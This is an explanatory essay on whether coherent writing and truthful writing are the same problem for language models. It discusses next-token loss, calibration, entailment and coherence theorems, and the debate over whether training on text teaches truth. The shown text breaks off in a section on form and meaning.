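# Whether writing coherently and writing truthfully are the same problem for language models

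## What language models are trained to do, and what coherent, likely and true mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use them to generate new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. They write fluent, well-organised prose, most of it true, but occasionally they write something false in the same assured style. People disagree about whether their fluency is evidence that they can tell what is true. Some hold that it is, because nothing could write coherently about the world at length without distinguishing what is accurate from what merely sounds likely. Others reply that coherence is a relation among words and truth is a relation between words and the world, so skill with words gives no assurance that the facts are right.

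### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) strictly defines the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. To produce longer text, a program repeatedly picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability that the model gives to a whole passage is the product of the next-token probabilities along it.

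Training starts from random parameters, which yield useless predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* explains for lay readers how training improves them. The network predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure compares that prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly toward the pattern that would have got it right. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The text isn't labeled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall distribution from those.

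Training lowers a model's loss, which measures in bits how improbable real text is under the model, averaged over tokens. The loss on a single token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text runs "The capital of Australia is" and the next word is "Canberra". If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, its loss on that word is 0.74 bits. At a probability of 0.3, the loss would be 1.74 bits, because halving a probability always adds one bit.

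Because the loss is an average over text, a model that is closer to the facts can have a higher loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that writers finish this sentence with "Canberra" two times in three and with "Sydney" one time in three. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 has an average loss of 0.92 bits. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 is closer to the facts, but its average loss is 2.22 bits because it gives such a low probability to "Sydney" when writers use it a third of the time. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, a paper on how to interpret the probabilities that language models produce, call this task distribution estimation: an ideal model would recover the distribution that generated the data, mistakes included. The proportions depend on the preceding text, though. "Sydney" would be much rarer after a page of a geography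 textbook than after a page of forum posts, and a good model's probabilities would change accordingly.

Turning a model's probabilities into text requires a rule for choosing each token. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, while the alternative is to always take the most probable token. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, the model will answer Sydney about three times out of ten with sampling and never with the other rule, though the model is the same in both cases. Wagner and Abend illustrate the effect of sampling with a survey of American adults on the shape of the Earth. A model that sampled its answers in the same proportions as the respondents would assert with full confidence that the Earth is flat in roughly one conversation out of ten.

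A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with something else that tends to follow questions in text. Chatbot developers therefore add post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model with the same loss on instructions paired with responses selected for being helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a separate reward model learns from the ratings, and training moves the language model toward answers that earn a high reward. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the result of the check can serve as the reward.

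Training with rewards changes what a model's probabilities mean. Each reward scores a single answer, not a distribution, so, as Wagner and Abend note, the model would get the most reward by putting all its probability on the best answer. Developers limit this by adding a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. Post-training could therefore raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.99 without giving the model any new information about Australia.

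### Five ways to finish a sentence

Here are five words that might end the sentence, each followed by a full stop so that the sentence ends there. The probabilities are invented, and the losses are calculated from them. Other endings, such as "beautiful", make up the remaining tenth or so of the probability.

| "The capital of Australia is …" | Invented probability | Loss if this ending comes next | The finished sentence |
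|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.74 bits | true |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 1.74 bits | plausible but false |
| Vienna | 0.001 | 9.97 bits | implausible, and false |
| banana | 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | nonsensical |
| of | 0.000001 | 19.9 bits | ungrammatical |

Someone who knew English but no geography could rule out "of" and "banana". Ruling out "Vienna" takes a little general knowledge. Choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" requires knowing the specific fact, because grammar and general sense don't favor either one.

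Real models produce a ladder much like this one. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with five endings each. One was "baking a cake inside", followed by "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible), "a sigh" (inconceivable) or "grasp" (ungrammatical). They measured the surprisal (negative log probability) of each ending in five neural models of 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal rose in that order. A baseline that only counted word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens failed to separate the categories, except for a slight difference between ungrammatical and inconceivable endings. The neural models had therefore learned more than which words occur together. The team also examined another model at ten points during its training, and the ungrammatical endings were the first to separate from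 the others.

But the study has no example like "Sydney", where an ordinary, sensible ending is false because of one particular fact. The freezer ending is physically impossible, and the sigh ending doesn't make sense. The results therefore bear on the lower rungs of the ladder, while the dispute is mostly about the top two.

The rungs help define four terms. Text is fluent if each sentence is grammatical and natural, so "of" breaks fluency but "Vienna" does not. A statement is plausible if a reader with general knowledge who doesn't know the answer could accept it. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, and "Sydney" is not very plausible to an Australian. Several sentences are coherent together if they keep to a topic and do not contradict each other. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest failure of coherence, a system that holds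 both that Paris is in France and that it is not. A statement is true if it agrees with how things are in the world.

A passage can be coherent and badly wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints two answers about the capital of Australia. The first, from a small chat model with half a billion parameters, correctly names Canberra in one sentence. The second, from a model trained with the paper's own method, opens with the same sentence, then adds that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over three million people. It also mentions real institutions, including the National Museum of Australia. The second answer is grammatical and stays on topic, and its claims about the city are consistent with one another. But Canberra is an inland city in the south-east with roughly half a million inhabitants, and Sydney is far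 larger. The answer contains at least three hallucinations under OpenAI's definition, which is plausible but false statements generated by a language model.

Calibration is a property of probabilities, not of sentences. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 60 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.6 are right. It still gets the other 40 per cent or so wrong. A model that gave a probability of 0.6 to each of a thousand answers and got them all right would be perfectly accurate but badly calibrated.

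### Three senses of "likely"

The word "likely" causes more trouble than any of these, because it has three meanings and arguments about language models slide between them.

A continuation is likely as text if it is the sort of thing that comes next in writing of this kind. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2024) compares three prompts: "The first person to walk on the Moon was" (Neil Armstrong), "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" (the Shire), and "Twinkle, twinkle" (little star). A reader sees a fact about the physical world, a fact about a fictional one, and a line of verse that states no fact. The bare model performs the same task for all three, which is to predict the likely next words.

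Likelihood as text is a mixture of things, and grammar is only one of them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string of words *s* as

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*),

where *m* is the message that a writer wants to express, *g* records whether the writer expresses it grammatically, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. A rare message can outweigh good grammar. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, finds the correct "The moons emerge" more surprising than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom have occasion to write about several moons. Truth has no term of its own in the equation. It can enter only through P(*m*), in so far as people express true messages more often than false ones.

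Likely sentences are often true. Willison (2024) quotes the paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which argues that if people are more accurate than chance, true sentences will be likelier than false ones. But writers also leave out what everyone knows. Wagner and Abend cite work in which language models leaned toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

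The banana example also involves the probability of an event, meaning how often something happens or how probable it is that it will. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show that the probability of an event, the probability of a text and the probability of a best answer can all differ. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the event has a probability of 0.6, regardless of what people write about it. A model might follow "The coin landed on" with "heads" far more often than that, since models have a known bias toward the word. A system rewarded for each correct prediction of the toss should answer "heads" every time.

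Text probability can also differ between events that people judge equally unlikely. When Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked people to rate the likelihood of their events from 0 to 100, the impossible ones averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, with no statistical difference between the two sets of ratings. The models still assigned a lower probability to baking a cake in a sigh, which is inconceivable, than to baking one in a freezer, which is merely impossible.

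Finally, a statement can be likely to be true, which depends on how well the evidence supports it. Which city is Australia's capital is not a matter of chance, but the evidence that it is Canberra is overwhelming. A statement can be well supported even when the event it describes was improbable. Ten heads in a row come up about once in a thousand attempts, but if somebody filmed a coin doing it yesterday, the statement that it did is almost certainly true. A statement can also be likely as text but unlikely to be true. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of completing "I went out with my friend Mr." with a surname, where "Smith" is the best guess but is probably wrong.

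Claims about calibration have the same ambiguity unless they specify which probability is being tested. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to treat the probability that a question-answering model will generate an answer as its confidence in that answer. They would instead have the model state a probability in its output, such as "60 per cent heads", though they acknowledge that current models often do this poorly.

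### What "the same problem" could mean

The claim that writing coherently and writing truthfully are the same problem can mean any of three things, and people who argue about it sometimes switch between them.

Coherence and truth are different properties. The paragraph about a coastal Canberra is coherent but false, while a list of unrelated facts can be true without being coherent. Logic links the two in one direction, because statements that contradict each other cannot all be true. A true text therefore never contradicts itself, but many false stories are consistent too.

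In *Why language models hallucinate*, a reply to OpenAI's post of the same name, Abbott argues that models don't learn coherence and truth from the same signal: they "are trained to produce fluent language, not to produce valid statements". Taken literally, this is not quite right about pretraining, because the loss has no term for fluency either. The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the text that actually came next, and good spelling, good grammar and correct facts such as "Canberra" all help with that. A correspondent on the mailing list where Abbott (2025) continued the discussion objected similarly, suggesting that fluent speech might be a by-product of training. He added that a model should learn meaning as readily as syntax where a short stretch of text contains enough context to settle the meaning, and less readily where the relevant context is long or remote.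 OpenAI's post announced a paper with a similar view, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which treats false statements as ordinary classification errors.

Still, a shared signal need not favour truth for its own sake. Hofweber and colleagues observe that a base model might learn its data most efficiently by using a simplified, inaccurate picture of the world. Pretraining would not penalise that inaccuracy. In post-training, the people who rate answers can reward truthfulness, along with concision or elegance. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article in Scientific American, says that nothing about the process checks whether the text is true. This is a fair description of pretraining but too strong for a chatbot whose developers have rewarded correct answers, although a rater's approval is an imperfect check.

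The training signal alone doesn't show whether the same ability lets a model write both coherently and truthfully. A network might need some internal record of the facts to predict text well, even though it isn't explicitly trained to build one, or it might rely on patterns that happen to produce true sentences most of the time. Abbott compares a language model to a 3D printer, which can make an exquisite object without being able to judge whether the object suits its purpose. The comparison assumes that training for one capability won't produce the other, which his opponents deny.

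Abbott soon wrote on the mailing list that he had been much too insistent that models do not understand the text they manipulate. He changed his position after a demonstration in which ChatGPT seemed to turn a short story about rotten fruit into a vector and back into a faithful summary. This was thin evidence because, according to ChatGPT's own output, it lacked the tools for this and was only showing what the result would look like. Marcus Daniels, another member of the list, had a better argument. Models can turn a scientific paper into working code, and often turn the code back into prose, which is hard to explain without some representation of what the paper means. But a network could represent what "The capital of Australia is Sydney" means without having anything inside it that marks the sentence as false. Researchers have to examine the networks themselves to find out whether such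 a marker exists, separate from the sentence's likelihood as text. It would also help to know whether factual accuracy improves in step with coherence as models grow, or improves late and suddenly, as some researchers have reported of "emergent" abilities.

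## The case that coherent writing already requires telling accurate from likely

One can argue, without looking inside a network, that a fluent model must have some way of telling what is accurate. The argument is based on the number of ways to be wrong, what training rewards, and what it takes to continue somebody else's text. The intuition behind it is older than language models. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls that people once widely assumed that fluent, general-purpose language processing was "AI complete", meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could do it.

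### Wrong answers outnumber right ones

Most facts could be replaced by false alternatives that read just as well. A person's birthday, for example, could be swapped for any of 364 other dates. Suppose a biography states twenty facts, and each has ten plausible answers, of which one is right. A model that picked among the plausible answers at random would get about two of the twenty right. Chatbots do far better than that when they write about well-known people, so something in them must favour right answers over wrong ones that are just as grammatical and sensible.

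The usual reply is that a model may favor true answers only because they appear more often in its training text. Suppose a hundred web pages give someone's birthday. Sixty have the right date, and the other forty give twenty different wrong dates, two pages each. A model that merely reproduced these proportions would make the right date thirty times as probable as any one wrong date. If it always chose the most probable answer, it would always get this birthday right. But if seventy of the hundred pages had copied one mistaken source, the same model would give the mistaken date every time.

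Frequency here has to mean how often a claim appears, not how often an exact sentence does, because most of the sentences a model writes don't occur in its training text. To benefit from the sixty pages, a model has to treat "born on 4 March" and "she shares her 4 March birthday with her brother" as evidence for the same date, which already takes some grasp of what sentences mean. The result is still a tally of what writers assert. A defender of the argument can answer that independent writers mostly agree because they are describing the same world, so the tally is a fairly good guide to the facts. This seems right, but it makes the model's accuracy depend on errors being scattered. In Krestnikov's (2026) *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, small models mostly showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule when right and wrong answers were equally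 frequent.

The counting argument therefore establishes that models are sensitive to something that usually goes along with truth. It doesn't identify what that is.

### What a fact is worth in bits

Training would build such a sensitivity only if it lowered the loss, and learning a fact does lower it. A model with no information about someone's birthday can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, on the date. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the right date has a loss near zero. If the date takes two tokens, the uninformed model's total loss is the same, with about 3.6 bits for the month and 4.9 for the day.

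But the loss is an average over all tokens. If the date occurs once in a document of 1,000 tokens, knowing it lowers the loss by 0.0085 bits per token. If the person appears in only one document in a million, the reduction over the whole training text is about nine billionths of a bit per token. Training therefore rewards facts only weakly, and it rewards whichever date the documents give, even if it is wrong.

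How weak the reward looks depends on what one compares it with. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split the expected loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains for even a perfect model because writers could have chosen other words. The rest is excess loss, which a better model could avoid. They take the following formula from experiments with Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind:

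L(*N*, *D*) = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Arora and Goyal interpret the constant 1.61 as the entropy of language. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹² training tokens has a loss of about 2.69 bits per token, of which only 0.37 bits is avoidable under that interpretation. The birthday accounts for 0.3 per cent of the total loss in its document but over 2 per cent of the avoidable part, if the document is otherwise typical.

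The same split explains how a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. If the model above had trained on a tenth as much text, its total loss would be only about 9 per cent higher, but its excess loss would be over 60 per cent higher. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings contribute to its excess loss. The exact figures hold only for one architecture and one way of dividing text into tokens. Nobody can measure the entropy of language from a corpus alone, so finding out how much of the loss on a given word was avoidable requires asking people.

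### Coherence leans on knowledge of the world

A birthday is an isolated fact. The argument is stronger for knowledge that affects whether the next sentence makes sense at all. Arora and Goyal use an old example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could be either group. Readers pick the councilmen because they know that demonstrations sometimes turn violent and that city councils don't like that. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same.

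A human reader is certain which group feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that is split evenly between the two groups incurs one bit of loss, all of it avoidable. According to Arora and Goyal, language models of around 2016 were split roughly evenly. Ordinary text doesn't include the question, but a model that links the pronoun to the wrong group will make worse predictions about the sentences that follow. Ambiguous pronouns are common enough in English for these mistakes to add up. However, the step from loss to comprehension is partly an assumption. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on suitable comprehension questions closely track its excess loss.

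The knowledge needed is also general. To resolve the pronoun, a model needs to know how councils and demonstrators tend to behave, not whether any particular council ever refused a permit. Such knowledge rules out "Vienna" in the sentence about Australia's capital, but the dispute is about "Sydney".

Coherent text also carries information about which statements follow from which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a version of this in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. Their simplest theorem assumes that writers pick sentences at random from those they believe. Anyone who writes that John has at least two cats also believes that he has at least one,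 so the weaker sentence is exactly as likely to come next as a repetition of the stronger one. The reverse does not hold, because some people who write "at least one" believe that John has exactly one cat, and they will never write "at least two". In general, *x* entails *y* if and only if *x* is as likely to be followed by *y* as by a repetition of *x*, or p(*xy*) = p(*xx*).

Real writers don't choose at random, and they avoid telling readers what they already know. For writers who balance being informative against being brief, the test becomes

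p(*xy*)/p(*x*$) = p(*yy*)/p(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares the chance that the writer adds *y* with the chance that the writer stops. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as writing *y* twice. A model that had learned the probabilities of such text perfectly would therefore contain every entailment between its sentences, although nobody had labelled any of them.

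Actual models are far from this ideal. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences if the sentences are four words long, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ if they are ten words long. A model has to generalise to make up for the missing data, and the paper speculates that the neural models of the time did not score rare sentences accurately enough. The argument covers meaning as a whole only if the ability to judge entailment captures all of semantics, a premise that a follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), makes explicit.

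According to a footnote, the proof only requires writers to say what they believe, and their beliefs can be false. This is the most important detail for the question of truth. A perfect model of such text could infer that if Sydney is the capital of Australia then Canberra is not, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it could identify the actual capital. Writers need entailment to avoid contradictions, but entailment alone doesn't establish which of the consistent descriptions fits the actual world.

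### Predicting text by modelling what produced it

The argument's most ambitious claim is that predicting text really well requires modeling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023, when Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever surpass humans. Sutskever answered that a system can predict the next token well only if it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that the model learns statistics, but said that compressing them requires understanding what about the world creates them. He thought that a model trained to predict the next token could deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead people to produce text.

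On Sutskever's view, the reality behind a forum post that names Sydney as Australia's capital includes the writer's false belief, and a model has to anticipate that mistake to predict the post well. Knowing that Canberra is the capital may help, since Sydney's size and fame make it a tempting wrong answer. But a model could also learn which sorts of writers say Canberra and which say Sydney, and represent both beliefs without marking either as correct. So even on this view, a good predictor understands why people write what they do, but needs a further step to determine which of them is right.

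Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turned a claim of this type into mathematics. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. They then show that a model trained to predict the token ends up with internal representations that are approximately

**f**(*x*) ≈ **A** · [log p(*c* | *x*)] + **b**,

where *x* is the context, the bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination *c* of the hidden concepts, and **A** and **b** are constants. The network's activations, in other words, are a linear recoding of what the context reveals about the concepts behind it. The result requires enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training, and the text has to come close to settling which concepts produced it. That last condition matters here. "The capital of Australia is Sydney"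 settles its topic and its language, but an honest mistake reads just like an honest truth. The theorem would deliver truth only if truth were among the concepts that generate text and if the text gave it away.

Theorems about ideal predictors also don't establish what a real network learns. The essay *Simulators* says that the most a model can learn from a dataset is the structure of the universe implied by all its examples together. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) quotes this claim and accepts that it may be correct, but doubts that it leads directly to superintelligence. The same caution applies to accuracy, because a network can predict well while learning much less than that upper bound.

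*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's laws. The team simulated planets moving around suns under those laws and trained a network of the kind used for language to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. The team then trained it briefly on examples of gravitational force, reasoning that a network that had already learned Newton's laws would need few examples to predict forces. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In a parallel test on the board game Othello, networks tended to extrapolate from the set of legal next moves rather than the full board position. That is roughly what one would expect if a network keeps the distinctions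 its predictions need and neglects the others.

The result depends on how the network is built. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the original network had a poor map of space because its designers had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens without encoding which were neighbours. When they used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training contexts, a network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. Both versions could predict well, one by fitting a curve and the other by modelling the cause, so the training objective doesn't determine which of these a network will learn.

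The planets example is stronger evidence against Sutskever's "underlying reality" than against accuracy. Kepler's ellipses correctly describe where planets go without explaining why, and a model could likewise get most facts right without understanding what makes them true. But a fitted curve may no longer hold in new situations. Sutskever sounded more cautious when he spoke with Patel again in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" and said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He said a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that AI systems make.

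### A theorem about long-range coherence

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the most precise result on what next-token training can achieve. They ask why a model that learns to predict one token at a time produces long, coherent passages. Their answer uses a checker, a program that reads the beginning of a real document and a *k*-token continuation, then outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 if the passage contradicts itself, contains a wrong calculation or misstates a fact. The checker's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the real continuations and on the model's, averaged over all positions in real documents. The model is indistinguishable from the training text, to within ε, if no checker up to a given size has an advantage greater than ε.

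Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss is enough to reach such a model. Their proof turns any successful checker into a way of improving the model. If a checker with advantage α detects the model breaking some rule, one can build a slightly larger model that contains the checker and lowers the probability of every continuation it flags. This reduces the loss by at least α²/4*k* per token. So if training a slightly larger model doesn't reduce the loss by ε²/4*k*, no checker with an advantage above ε can exist, and one can conclude this without knowing what the checkers are. The loss can't keep falling forever, so only a limited number of model sizes are bad ones to stop at, and a size picked at random from a long enough list is good with at least 90 per cent probability.

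For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of ten percentage points, the loss difference α²/4*k* is only 0.000025 nats, or about 0.00004 bits, per token. That is less than a two-hundredth of the difference the birthday made in its document. A model can be that close to the best achievable loss and still break some rule noticeably more often than real text does, which suggests that small differences in loss can matter a great deal for coherence.

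The checkers that Cao and Vempala have in mind include factual checks, so the theorem bears on truth. But it compares the model's output with the training text, so it guarantees truth only as far as that text is true. If the text names the wrong capital in 5 per cent of the places where it names one, a model that did so 5 per cent of the time would pass. A model that never made the mistake could, in principle, be distinguished from the text by its greater accuracy.

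Rare facts get even less protection, because the advantage is an average over all passages. Suppose one passage in a thousand names a national capital. A model that got every capital wrong would give the checker an advantage of at most 0.001, so a guarantee with ε = 0.01 would not rule it out. Ruling it out requires a smaller ε, and the required model size grows with 1/ε⁴, so a model must be ten thousand times larger for ε to be ten times smaller. A checker that tests many unrelated facts must also be big enough to store them, and the required model grows with the checker. The guarantee is much stronger for coherence than for obscure facts, because contradictions and broken grammar can turn up in any document and a small checker can catch many of them.

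The proof also covers only recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind most current language models. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the full distribution of text, and does not establish how much data that would take. The resulting network may also need an exponentially long time to run. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that starts "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The author of such a text can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that sees only the product has to factor it. Researchers believe that no practical computation can factor large enough numbers. A model can thus be unable to produce the true continuation even when a simple program could recognise it by multiplying the primes.

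### Joining fragments

The mailing-list correspondent who answered Abbott's objection that models learn only fluent language gave a less formal version of the argument in September 2025. He pictured a model as stitching fragments of text together according to rules about which joins are compatible. He compared this to DNA repair machinery, which will join two stretches that were not originally adjacent if they overlap plausibly enough, but will effectively never join two that are too dissimilar. On this picture, human language has many more regularities than linguists ever wrote down as rules, but few enough for a network with billions of parameters to capture nearly all of them.

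The rules for joining fragments include meaning as well as syntax, and he thought that meaning needs more context. A verb usually agrees with a subject a few words away. But a character's dive into a lake in chapter twenty of a novel may be wrong only because chapter two mentioned that he can't swim. On his account, a model could write the dive in perfect grammar and still miss the contradiction.

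He offered this as a metaphor and said he didn't know how the models work. Still, it fits Cao and Vempala's theorem, in which longer passages require larger models, and it predicts that errors of meaning should be more common when the context that would prevent them is farther away. It explains inconsistency better than plain factual error. "The capital of Australia is" contains all the context anyone needs, and so does "Her birthday is" once the person has been named. A model that gets an obscure birthday wrong lacks the date itself, which it may have seen only once or never, and more context won't supply it.

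### Two claims of different strength

The argument gives good support to the weak claim that nobody can write coherently at length without some sensitivity to fact. Pronouns, entailments and ordinary expectations all depend on it. In "The council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", for example, working out who "they" are requires knowing how councils and demonstrators usually behave. Models that handle such things correctly must have learned a good deal about how the world works, so it is a mistake to say they have learned only word order.

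The argument doesn't establish the strong claim that whoever can write coherently can also write truthfully. The answer about a coastal Canberra is a small counterexample, and changing facts in a biography shows why such cases are possible. If a birthday moves from 4 March to 9 March, probably no other sentence in the book conflicts with it, so a writer could be coherent without knowing the date. If the birth year moves by fifty years, it conflicts with the schooling, the marriage and the military service. Coherence constrains a fact more when more of the text depends on it, which is a reason to expect models to be more reliable about the outlines of a life than about its details. But if every date in the biography moves by fifty years, along with the wars and the prime ministers, the conflicts disappear, and the error can be found only by comparing the book with something outside it.

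## The case that coherence and truth are different properties

In September 2025 Russ Abbott, an emeritus professor of computer science at California State University, Los Angeles, read OpenAI's explanation of why language models hallucinate and thought that hallucination needed no explanation. OpenAI had observed that nothing in the training text marks a statement as true or false. Abbott agreed, and saw no reason to expect a model to separate valid statements from invalid ones if its training never does. For the same reason, he rejected OpenAI's proposal that tests penalise confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty. He argued that this conflicts with the goal of the training, since nobody intended language models to know things, only to manipulate words.

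### What Abbott claimed and what he withdrew

Abbott continued the argument on a mailing list, where he added that a model trained entirely on false statements would presumably be just as confident as one trained on true ones. He wrote that if a model reliably produces true sentences, the network itself deserves no credit. Even training only on true text would not guarantee true output, because the model might swap parts of similar sentences. For example, it could read that Canberra is the capital of Australia and Wellington is the capital of New Zealand, and switch the cities.

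A model could surely learn to write fluently from false text. A student taught from false textbooks would also be confident and wrong, but that doesn't mean a student with good textbooks can't tell truth from error. Real training text contains both, so the question is whether a model can learn to tell them apart.

Abbott's comparison with a 3D printer rests on the principle that nobody should expect a system that produces something to assess it for properties the system wasn't built to evaluate. That seems right about printers, which execute a design file and get no feedback about whether the object works. But suppose engineers trained a machine on millions of their designs to predict each next part. Engineers put handles where hands can reach them and make load-bearing walls thicker, so the machine would have to learn a good deal about function to predict well, even though nobody set out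 to teach it that. Abbott saw no reason to expect "new and unrelated capabilities" from a language model, but this argument depends on the capabilities being unrelated to what the model is trained to do. Training determines what a system is rewarded for, but the system may also learn other things if they help it earn the reward.

Abbott (2025) claimed that nobody builds language models to understand the text they generate or to determine whether it is factually correct. On 12 September he withdrew the claim about understanding, after recalling how ChatGPT had summarised his story about rotten fruit, but he did not withdraw the claim about factual correctness. He proposed to find out what a model's internal encoding of a sentence contains by encoding some awkward cases and decoding them again. One was a contradiction: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, Socrates is immortal. Another said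 that George Washington led the troops in the American Revolutionary War in the nineteenth century and became president in 1789.

A reader can detect the contradiction about Socrates by logic alone. A reply in the thread, *Hallucinations* (2025), suggested having Claude, Anthropic's model, write it out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The story about Washington would pass that check, because a man could be president first and command an army later. A reader has to know when the war took place to see what is wrong with the story.

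### Probability is not grammaticality either

Linguists had a similar argument about grammar decades earlier. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), quoted in Language Log's *Furious sleeping continues*, Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule both out "on identical grounds". He concluded that being grammatical is not the same as being probable.

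His conclusion has held up better than his prediction about statistical models. In the Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman says that old-fashioned statistical methods had refuted the prediction by the late 1990s. A model that only counts exact sequences couldn't tell Chomsky's grammatical string from the ungrammatical one. But a model that groups words by how writers use them can rate the grammatical string higher even if none of its word pairs appeared in the training text, because adjectives often come before nouns there, and nouns before verbs. Anyone who repeats the test today needs a new sentence, since Chomsky's is all over the internet.

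In Hu and colleagues' account of string probability, an ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. The account also explains how a model can learn grammar even though probability and grammaticality differ. When two strings express nearly the same message and only one has a grammatical error, the error accounts for most of the difference in their probability.

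Hu and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical versions were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. Within pairs, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. But when the two sentences were unrelated English sentences drawn at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75 per cent of the time, even with scores adjusted for length and word frequency.

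This is a problem for Abbott's argument, because training text doesn't label sentences as grammatical or as true, yet the models learned most of the grammar in these tests. A model can learn two different properties from one training signal if the text contains enough evidence of each. Hu and colleagues also warn against testing for such knowledge by simply asking the model. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know the same grammar but be unable to answer a question about which sentences are grammatical. Likewise, a model might write accurately but be poor at judging whether statements are true.

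Comparing the probabilities of two sentences with the same message can isolate grammar, but it can't isolate truth, because sentences with the same message are either both true or both false. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are equally grammatical, but they differ in truth because they express different messages. Any gap between their probabilities therefore reflects both truth and everything else that makes people write one more often, such as Sydney's fame.

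### Form, meaning and use

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the more radical argument that text alone cannot teach a model what words are about. They hold that a system which learns only from form "has a priori no way to learn meaning", where form is the marks on the page and meaning is the connection between those marks and something outside language.

*The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* presents a well-known thought experiment to lay readers. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks, so it has nothing useful to send.

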